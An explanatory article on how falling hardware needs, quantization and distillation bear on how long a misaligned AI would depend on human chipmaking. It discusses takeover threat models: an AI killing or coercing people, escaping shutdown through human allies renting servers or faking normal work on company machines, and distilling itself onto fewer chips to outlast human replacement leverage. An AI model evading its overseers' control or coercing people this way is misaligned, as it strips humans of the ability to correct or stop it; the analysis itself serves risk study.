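# Algorithmic efficiency and how many chips a misaligned AI would need

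## Why would a misaligned AI depend on new chips?

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach the same level of ability. A chess program that plays as well as its predecessor with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient. In artificial intelligence (AI), efficiency is discussed mostly because it makes models cheaper to build and use. It also bears on a dispute about how long a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, would depend on people. AI runs on chips, chips fail, and at present only an industry run by people can replace them. Some writers infer that a misaligned AI would need humanity for years or decades. Others reply that such an AI could do the same work with less and less hardware, so refusing to supply it with new chips would matter little.

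### Training, running and copying

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The GPU's advantage is that it can perform many calculations at the same time, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers, and they rate a chip by how many it completes per second (FLOP/s).

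Training exposes a model to large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters (often loosely called weights). These are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes. Inference is running the finished model, and inference compute is the number of operations that takes. The parameters have to be in memory while the model runs, so a chip's memory can matter as much as its speed.

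Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That figure is a projection from an older forecasting model, for a system he assumed would arrive around 2036, but the exact number matters less here than the large gap between training and running. A misaligned AI that already existed would not have to repeat its training and could get by with the hardware for inference, though making a smaller version of itself would require some further training.

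The amount of hardware needed for inference depends on how many copies of the AI have to run. One copy needs enough memory for its parameters and enough speed to work at a useful pace, and a population needs that many times over. Jason Li's report of October 2026, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the amount of text that a laboratory's models process in a day by the amount a human worker gets through in reading, thinking and writing. It estimates 7 million digital workers, who can do only the tasks that AI already manages.

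A system's hardware floor is the smallest number of chips on which it can keep a stated level of ability. That floor may be very low for one copy that can answer an engineer's questions, but knowing it would help little in estimating the floor for a population of copies that runs mines, power stations and chip factories.

### The case for dependence

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this argument in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that humans and the AI would probably both lose such a conflict.

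The post's argument starts with electricity. Data centres draw on an external grid, people run the power stations, and the stations contain countless parts that break and need newly made replacements. The chips also need replacing, after about five to seven years by the post's estimate. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few firms can carry out each step, the steps take place in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found that knowledge hard to copy. An AI that killed everyone would therefore destroy the system that sustained it, which the post calls a potential murder-suicide.

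AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but argues that the AI could not be confident of this without trying. If it first killed the only competent workforce, its whole future would depend on skills it had never used. Dexterous robots would reduce the risk without removing it, because most people have good hands and still find particular crafts hard to learn. The AI could practise beforehand, but humans would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

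The post also considers an AI that enslaves or persuades people with the necessary skills until it has learned those skills itself. It would need all of these people to cooperate, across many countries, which AI Impacts thinks is much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. The post answers that the scenario already assumes long-term goals, which an AI can pursue only while it exists. The argument wouldn't apply to an AI without such goals, but that AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone.

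One reader objected in a comment under the post that it never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial remedies. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), suggested some remedies. The AI might find a much simpler way to manufacture its own hardware, keep some humans at work (perhaps for generations), or own enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair. Another reader thought the premise incoherent, since an agent able to kill everybody in an instant would already have secured its independence.

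These replies don't refute the core of the argument, but they show how narrow it is. The argument gives an AI a reason to delay killing the last people who can make chips, but no reason to leave them in charge. It is consistent with an AI controlling the chip industry by threats.

A blog essay, *The Silicon Leash*, estimates from the structure of the chip industry that any superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmaking for at least 10 to 20 years. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and USCC confirms that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes these machines. According to the essay, ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology and has over 5,000 suppliers, while a leading chip factory (a "fab") costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. To show that chipmaking also depends on unwritten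 skill, the essay compares two chipmakers with the same ASML equipment. In 2025, more than 90% of the 3-nanometre-generation chips made by Taiwan's TSMC worked, against about 50% of Samsung's.

The figure of 10 to 20 years is less well supported than the facts around it. The essay doesn't derive it from a model, and the long lead times are those of human firms with human staff. The Samsung comparison is also imperfect. The yields are outside estimates, and Samsung was using a different transistor design, according to a footnote, so unwritten skill may not explain the whole gap. The essay also assumes that the AI needs the newest generation of chips. The efficiency reply proposes that an AI could run on a small number of older or cruder ones, in which case the ultraviolet machines would no longer matter to the argument.

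### How long the dependence might last

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines when an AI population would no longer depend on humans. The population is self-sufficient if, together with its chips, its robots and the industry that makes and powers them, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Being able to learn the necessary jobs is not enough. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the AI might lose power before it learned to run them. Cotra thinks the gap between AI being able to do this work and actually doing it would be short, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

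She thinks a self-sufficient population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, debated that forecast later in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

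Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is poor, and AI progress improves software. Lee argues that robot hands cannot match human touch, but his main concern is wear and repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body that works for decades. He once reported on a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first fully capable humanoid prototype to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

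They also disagree about unwritten skill. Lee imagines every semiconductor employee vanishing, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that firms will have trained AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. But trial and error takes time, and the chips of an AI with no supplier would wear out meanwhile.

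Cotra and Lee both expect a stage, well before full self-sufficiency, at which AI could run an industrial society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra would like to track how many people that takes. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions, and says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that low before robots can do everything, because so many of the remaining jobs are scattered, such as a repair at one particular mine in Chile. Neither has a map of the whole industry to count from, and their dates are based on judgement.

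### Wear and the off switch

Refusing to supply chips works differently from having the people who run data centres switch them off. Switching off takes effect at once, but only on machines that people can find and reach. Cold Takes describes how a population of AIs might escape it. Human allies could rent property and servers for them, or the AIs could fake normal work on a company's machines while using them as a headquarters.

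A chip in a secret bunker wears out like any other, so its owner must eventually get a replacement from somebody. Humans can refuse to make or supply new chips, and the influence this gives them is their replacement leverage. It requires no raid and no knowledge of where the machines are, and it gives the AI a reason to keep chipmakers alive and bargain with them. But it cannot stop an attack under way, and an AI with a fresh stock could do years of damage before the lack of new chips affected it. The leverage also lasts only as long as chipmakers are able to refuse, and the human allies who rent servers for an AI could buy chips for it too.

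### The efficiency reply

Greater efficiency would weaken both kinds of influence, since a smaller system is easier to hide and a given stock of chips supports it for longer. The number of copies that can run equals the number of working chips divided by the chips each copy needs. An AI with a million chips could run 10,000 copies if each needed 100 chips. If 90% of the chips failed but better methods cut the requirement to ten chips per copy, it could still run 10,000. Once the number of chips needed per copy stops falling, further failures reduce the number of copies.

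Two ways of reducing the number of chips needed come up throughout the debate. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantization stores a model's numbers, and computes with them, using fewer bits. In her post, first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says self-sufficient AIs might begin by distilling themselves and tightening their code so that more copies fit on the same hardware. In her view, they would eventually "mine out" the gains from software and have to build more hardware. But her definition of self-sufficiency requires unending growth, while the efficiency reply requires only that enough copies keep working until a new chip supply exists. That supply would also be easier to start if the AIs needed few chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a scenario in which one robot builds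 others from salvage, which he says wouldn't work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it.

The reply rests on five premises, any of which could be false. The sections below test them in turn.

1. **The hardware needed for a given ability falls fast.** It has to fall at least as quickly as chips fail, or the population shrinks from the start.
2. **It keeps falling when chips are scarce.** Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Progress measured in an industry whose stock grows every year may not carry over to an AI whose stock is dwindling.
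3. **The hardware floor is low.** Expert ability may require a certain amount of stored knowledge and computation however good the method, and running an industry may require a great many copies.
4. **The existing stock outlasts the time needed to build a new supply.** With chips that last five to seven years and a dependence of 10 to 20, it does not, unless a small surviving fraction of the chips is enough. Cotra's forecast would leave a much shorter gap to bridge than Lee's.
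5. **Nothing else binds first.** An AI that needs only a handful of chips still needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and some means of doing physical work. If people control those, they keep a hold over it even when the other four premises are true.

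## How fast is the hardware needed for a given ability falling?

The efficiency reply works only if hardware needs fall at least as fast as chips fail. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from nothing to several hundredfold. Some of this spread is statistical uncertainty, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things: the computation needed to train a model, the number of parameters it needs, and the price of its output. Writers discussing how many chips a finished AI needs often quote figures for training or price, which measure this only indirectly.

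### Compute for training

The standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which researchers at Epoch AI published in 2024. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how poorly it predicts. The researchers fitted an equation of this form to the results:

L = E + A/(qN)^α + B/(rD)^β

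Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q and r describe how efficiently a given year's methods use parameters and data. The researchers assumed that both grow exponentially. If q doubles, a model with half as many parameters reaches the same loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so if q and r both double, a quarter of the compute is enough.

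One study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 3 per year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 64 and 1.5. People who quote the figure of 3 usually omit this interval. Growth in compute contributed more than better methods to the improvement of language models over the period studied.

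These data come from published models, not controlled experiments, and each developer may have chosen how much compute to use partly based on how good its methods were. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can distort the result. If the developers with the best methods in a given year also spend the most on compute, the estimate of progress in methods comes out too low, because the equation has no direct measure of the quality of methods and attributes these developers' success to compute. If the developers with the best methods have small budgets, the estimate comes out too high. Whitfill argues that the bias could be large in either direction.

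An earlier Epoch AI study found that the measured pace could also vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. Early models could reach an easy target with some extra compute, so better methods seem to have added little. They might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a difficult target, in which case better methods explain almost all of the gain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The researchers tried to avoid depending on any single benchmark because good models soon score so high on it that their scores no longer show which is better. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the difference between the two predicts the score. On this scale,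 the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much more compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in one generation share methods and data. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

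That estimate is fragile because each Llama generation supplied only four models. Taken separately, the three generations give falls of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and with statistical error the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They left out distilled models because the compute used to train such a model doesn't include the compute that went into the larger model it imitates. Their equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain over roughly a decade at about 3,360 times for 2023 compute budgets and perhaps only 20 times for very small ones.

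### Catching up with an existing model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best models become through better methods when compute stays the same. Catch-up progress may be faster because a follower can train on the leading model's output and already knows that the goal is attainable.

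The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum fell. The median fall across levels was 16 times a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, was 57 times, which the title rounds up. The author expected a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

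The yearly fall varies greatly between score levels. At a score of 50 it was about 2-fold, based on only two models. At 45 it was almost 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months of 2025. Extrapolating a steep fall over a few months to a full year gives a very large number, and this one level strongly affects the headline figure. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

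Readers on LessWrong raised several objections to *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. One argued that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which were easy to catch up with because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The author repeated the calculation without those two models and got a weighted average of 44× per year, with the median still at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim but still preferred the median, which a single unusual model hardly affects.

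The same reader thought that a method producing such scattered results couldn't be reliable. The author agreed that the exact number was uncertain, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above the previously believed factor of 3 a year. The data also has gaps. Nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of the compute behind its o1 model, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If it did, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

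Other objections suggest that even 16 is too high. Developers of later models have had more chances to tune them to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions have ended up in training data. Later models also more often reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to running the model. The two nevertheless ended up close together. In September 2025, the known model that scored 65 with the least training compute was from the Chinese company DeepSeek and used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The reader predicted that a year later about 3 × 10^23 would be enough, a fall of nearly 13 times, with an 80% interval from about 4 to 63. The reader added that any such figure would overstate real catch-up progress.

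### The size of the model

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies how much ability large language models (LLMs) get from each parameter, and so how much memory a given ability takes up. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by its actual number of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

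To build the reference scale, the researchers trained a series of small models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss from size. Models this small mostly score near chance on difficult tests, so the researchers added larger, well-trained open models to work out how loss translates into benchmark scores. They could then convert any model's benchmark score to a loss, and that loss to an equivalent size on the reference scale.

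They applied this to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given performance falls by a factor of almost 11 each year.

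Xiao and colleagues cite MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model that matched or beat Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters. The team behind the law also makes MiniCPM, so this is not an independent example. More generally, a developer can raise a small model's density without better methods by training it on far more data than the reference model, which is always trained on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words). This still helps whoever has to run the model, but the saving comes from spending more on training.

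The densing law also fails for memorised facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026, all with parameters that anyone can download. If facts followed the law, the accuracy of models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Models of a given size did improve on reasoning tests, but they did not store more facts. An AI whose expertise depends on a lot of memorised detail may therefore shrink much less than reasoning benchmarks suggest.

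### From the frontier to a gaming card

Epoch AI has measured how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer GPU, the kind sold for video games, to match the performance of the best models at a given time. It first worked out the largest model that fits on such a card. Stored at about four bits per number, each parameter takes up 0.54 bytes on average. The model also needs about 6.6 gibibytes of memory for its record of the text it is processing, and other software needs about 2. A card with 24 gigabytes then has room for some 27 billion parameters, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and costs less than $2,500, has room for about 40 billion.

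The best open models within these limits trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index and by a little over 7 months on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where people compare answers and vote, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI's data lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters and an LM Arena rating of 1,275. Google's Gemma 2, released a year later, has 27 billion parameters and a rating of 1,286. If the parameter count for GPT-4 is right, the later model achieved a slightly higher rating with about one sixty-seventh of the parameters.

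The newest models in that comparison date from August 2025. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models of any size have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index, and a 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. Open-weight models evidently still catch up quickly, but these later figures don't show how much hardware they need.

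The lag on a single card may be longer in real use than on benchmarks, because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's memory calculation also assumes short texts of about 8,000 tokens, while reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length, the record of the text takes up about 15 gibibytes, so the RTX 5090 has room for roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. A user who accepted slower or poorer output could fit a larger model on the same card. Part of the progress also comes from better cards, since the size limit rose by more than 40% when the RTX 5090 replaced its predecessor. An AI that had to keep using the older card would not get that gain.

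### Prices

The price of AI output at a given level of performance has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate depends on the level chosen, and elsewhere Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900 times a year. By Tsinghua University's figures, a million tokens of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 at the end of 2022 and about 7.5 cents in August 2024, a fall of roughly 28 times a year.

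Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because a cheap model may need many more tokens to finish it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price of running a whole benchmark. For a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, that price fell by about 5 to 10 times a year. Over the same period, much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. An AI that only had to keep its present abilities would benefit from the falling price. If it had to stay ahead of rival systems under human control, the rising cost of the best results would matter more.

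Hardware is only one component of these prices. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to economic forces and better chips as well as better algorithms. A company that cuts its profit margin lowers the price without reducing the number of chips needed. Newer chips do more work for the same money, but an AI cut off from new supplies couldn't buy them. Chips may also be improving faster than their rated speed implies. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

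### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows the main estimates converted to yearly rates. A rate of 3× means that a third of the original amount is enough after one year.

| Source | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a fixed quality of prediction | About 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability, without distilled models | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
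| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing model | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for a fixed benchmark performance | 11× to 12× |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Parameters for a fixed recall of facts | No measurable fall |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI | Price of output at a fixed performance | 9× to 900× |

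The lowest training estimate covers only how well a model predicts text. It leaves out later stages of training, which have added a great deal to what models can do, and largely misses the benefit of learning from a stronger model. MIRI's figure includes both. At least part of the gap between 3 and 16 therefore comes from this difference in coverage rather than from an error in either estimate.

Models' familiarity with the test questions pushes the estimates up. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Most of the estimates in the table rely on public benchmarks, so they probably make catching up look easier than it is.

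The selection of models has a similar effect. Both the densing law and MIRI's method track the most efficient models at each date. As more companies release small models, the top one becomes more likely to be a model that happens to suit the test. An AI that needed a wide range of abilities might not do as well across all of them.

Some real savings don't appear in the figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that chips rarely reach their rated speed, and that engineers work hard to keep the achieved share from falling as chips become faster and more of them run together. If the share stays level, this work counts as zero progress. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could put the same effort into raising the share, but the gain would be limited, because a chip that already achieves 40% of its rated speed can become at most 2.5 times as productive.

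### From yearly rates to numbers of chips

The number of chips a task will need in a few years depends mostly on which published rate is used. Suppose a task needs 1,000 chips today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, the task will need 37 chips after three years. If it falls by a factor of 20 each year, the task will need an eighth of a chip. MIRI's 80% interval runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 200 a year, which gives a range from 125 chips down to about one eight-thousandth of a chip.

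The rates of 3 and 20 times a year are also both for training compute, and the hardware needed to run a model may not fall as fast. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If a twentyfold saving is divided equally between the two, the number of parameters falls only about 4.5-fold. If the number of chips is proportional to the number of parameters, the 1,000 chips would then become 11 after three years, or 192 at the rate of 3 times a year. A developer can make a model smaller than this by training it on more data, which is one reason the densing law gives a higher figure.

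A small model that matches a large one by reasoning for longer needs less memory but may need nearly as much computation per task. For example, a model with a tenth of the parameters that writes five times as much still needs about half the computation. The average output length of reasoning models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

Projecting such progress over three years would also be a long extrapolation, since most of the trend lines in MIRI's analysis cover less than a year and a half, and some cover only months. The rates come from an industry whose new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and they are weak evidence of how far a model can shrink before it loses an ability completely. The resulting figure of an eighth of a chip is meaningful only if the model's parameters still fit in the memory of whatever hardware is left.

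For an AI that already has its weights, the relevant measure is the hardware needed to run a model with a given ability, not training compute. Prices matter only if the AI has to rent or buy hardware. The densing law and the consumer-GPU lag come closest to this measure, although both mostly compare different models. A better training method doesn't make an existing AI smaller. To run on less hardware, the AI has to train a replacement or compress itself, and either could lose some abilities.

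If a fifth of the AI's chips failed each year, it could keep the same number of copies running as long as the number of chips needed per copy fell by a factor of 1.25 a year. Every central estimate in the table is well above that, except the one for memorised facts. Even a rate far below the densing law's would more than make up for the failures, for as long as the AI could keep finding and applying better methods.

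## What does distillation save, and what is lost?

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. An AI that had to move to fewer chips could be the teacher for its own replacement. Whether this works depends on how small the student can be before it loses an ability the AI needs, and on whether the AI still has enough compute to train it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

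A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. In ordinary training, it learns only which token came next at each position. Suppose the text reads "the pump is" and the next word is "leaking". For the same text, a teacher model might give "leaking" a probability of 60%, "broken" 25% and "purple" almost none. The student can learn from all of these probabilities, which also show that "broken" would have been a sensible guess.

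Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the student a loss with two main parts:

L = −(1 − λ) log q(x) − λτ² Σ p_τ(a) log q_τ(a)

Here x is the token that actually came next, and q(x) is the probability the student gave it. The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_τ(a) and q_τ(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. The temperature τ adjusts how spread out these probabilities are, and values above 1 make unlikely tokens count for more. The weight λ sets how much the student learns from the teacher instead of the text. The second part is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the main experiments, λ and τ were both 1, so the student learned only from the teacher's unaltered probabilities.

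In a simpler method, which needs no probabilities, the teacher writes out solutions to many problems, including its reasoning, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the student then sees only the situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice at recovering, and its errors may compound. It can also pick up the teacher's confident style without the teacher's accuracy.

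On-policy distillation deals with the first problem by having the student write the solution and the teacher grade it, token by token. The penalty for each token is

log q(token) − log p(token)

where q is again the student's probability and p the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. Averaged over the student's own writing, the penalty is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree completely. Reinforcement learning (RL) also lets the student make its own attempts, but usually gives a single mark for the whole attempt, so the student doesn't find out which step was wrong. The teacher's part is fairly cheap, because it can grade a finished text in one pass while the smaller model does the slow work of writing.

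The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Alibaba's small Qwen3 models with both methods. The students first learned from the teachers' written answers, then from the teachers' grading of the students' own answers.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their law for the student's loss has this form:

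L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the student learns from. The term g depends on how good the teacher is and how good the student could have become through ordinary training. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

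Improving the teacher beyond a certain point makes the student worse, and the factor g explains why. A better teacher has a lower L_T, which helps the student, but it is also harder to imitate, which raises g. Past that point, the rise in g outweighs the benefit of a lower L_T. The researchers call this the capacity gap. Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short solutions than from a frontier model's long ones. A very capable AI might therefore be a poor teacher for a very small student. It could shrink in stages, using each student to teach a smaller one, but each stage would require additional computation and could lose something.

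Distillation needed less computation than ordinary training when the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and a teacher already existed or had other uses. A company that wants one small model and has no teacher does better to train it directly. A misaligned AI would automatically meet the condition about the teacher.

In these experiments, ordinary training always caught up with distillation when given enough data or computation. Distillation needed less training to reach the best performance possible for a model of a given size, but it did not raise that limit. If this holds for other abilities, distillation helps an AI get closer to its hardware floor but does not lower it. However, the study measured how well models predict English web text, which is quite different from solving engineering problems.

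### How much ability survives

Reasoning models give more direct evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with large-scale RL, then used 800,000 examples generated by R1 to fine-tune smaller open models. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already has general abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares these students with a 32-billion-parameter model that went through more than 10,000 steps of RL without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

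| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| RL without a teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about one twenty-first of the teacher's parameters but kept about nine tenths of the teacher's score in mathematics and a slightly smaller share in the other two subjects. The smallest student lost far more. It scored 33.8% in science, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

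Distillation also clearly beat RL on a model of the same size. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to create R1, which matters a lot for most developers but not for an AI that already exists. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger models and more RL. That limitation matters less for an AI that only needs to keep its existing capabilities.

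By 2026, small models were doing much better. VibeThinker-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 94.3 on the 2026 edition of AIME and 80.2 on a later version of LiveCodeBench, according to Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. Its training combined synthetic data, fine-tuning, several rounds of RL and a step in which the model learned from its own earlier output, so it isn't a purely distilled model. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports a wider gap to the best large models on science questions that need broad knowledge than in mathematics or programming. This fits the earlier finding that models of a given size have not been storing more facts over time.

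On-policy distillation is particularly poor at teaching new facts. The student learns only from tokens it generates, and it will almost never generate a fact it was not trained on, so the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains the student on the relevant documents first.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studies problems that a student model can't yet solve. It distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the students reached 76%, 46% and 34% of the teacher's accuracy, from largest to smallest.

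Nearly all of the improvement came from problems that the students could sometimes solve before distillation. The researchers had given each student 32 or 48 attempts at every problem beforehand. The problems that a student never solved in those attempts made up between 23% and 60% of the total, but contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. Distillation made the students more reliable and rarely enabled them to solve new problems, though the largest student made clear progress on the hardest set.

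The students also became worse at ending their reasoning. Within the first ten training steps, the share of responses in which the smallest student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. Often the student had already written the correct value but continued until it reached the length limit. In a typical response that ran on, the teacher never gave the token that ends the reasoning a probability above about one in ten million, so the student had no signal from which to learn to stop. A small model that doesn't stop can use up much of the computation that its size was supposed to save.

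VibeThinker's results suggest that these limits of small models may not be permanent. On AIME 2026, the two smaller Qwen3 students with long reasoning scored a tenth of their teacher's score or less, while VibeThinker, which is only somewhat larger than either, solved almost every problem. The Qwen3 students had just 142 steps of distillation and no reward for correct answers. Longer and more varied training can evidently do much more, at least for competition mathematics.

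An exam problem is also short, and its answer is easy to check. Maintaining a power station involves months of decisions, many about faults that no training example covers. None of these experiments tests how well a student sustains that kind of work.

An AI could lose less capability in distillation by training several small specialists instead of one small generalist. Thinking Machines Lab notes that, within their own field, small models with strong training often outperform larger general ones. If the AI needed only one speciality at a time, the same few chips could run a metallurgy model and later an electrical one, but the AI would have to know in advance which specialities it would need. Developers already do the reverse, combining several specialists' abilities in one model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers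 to train its large Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### What the training costs

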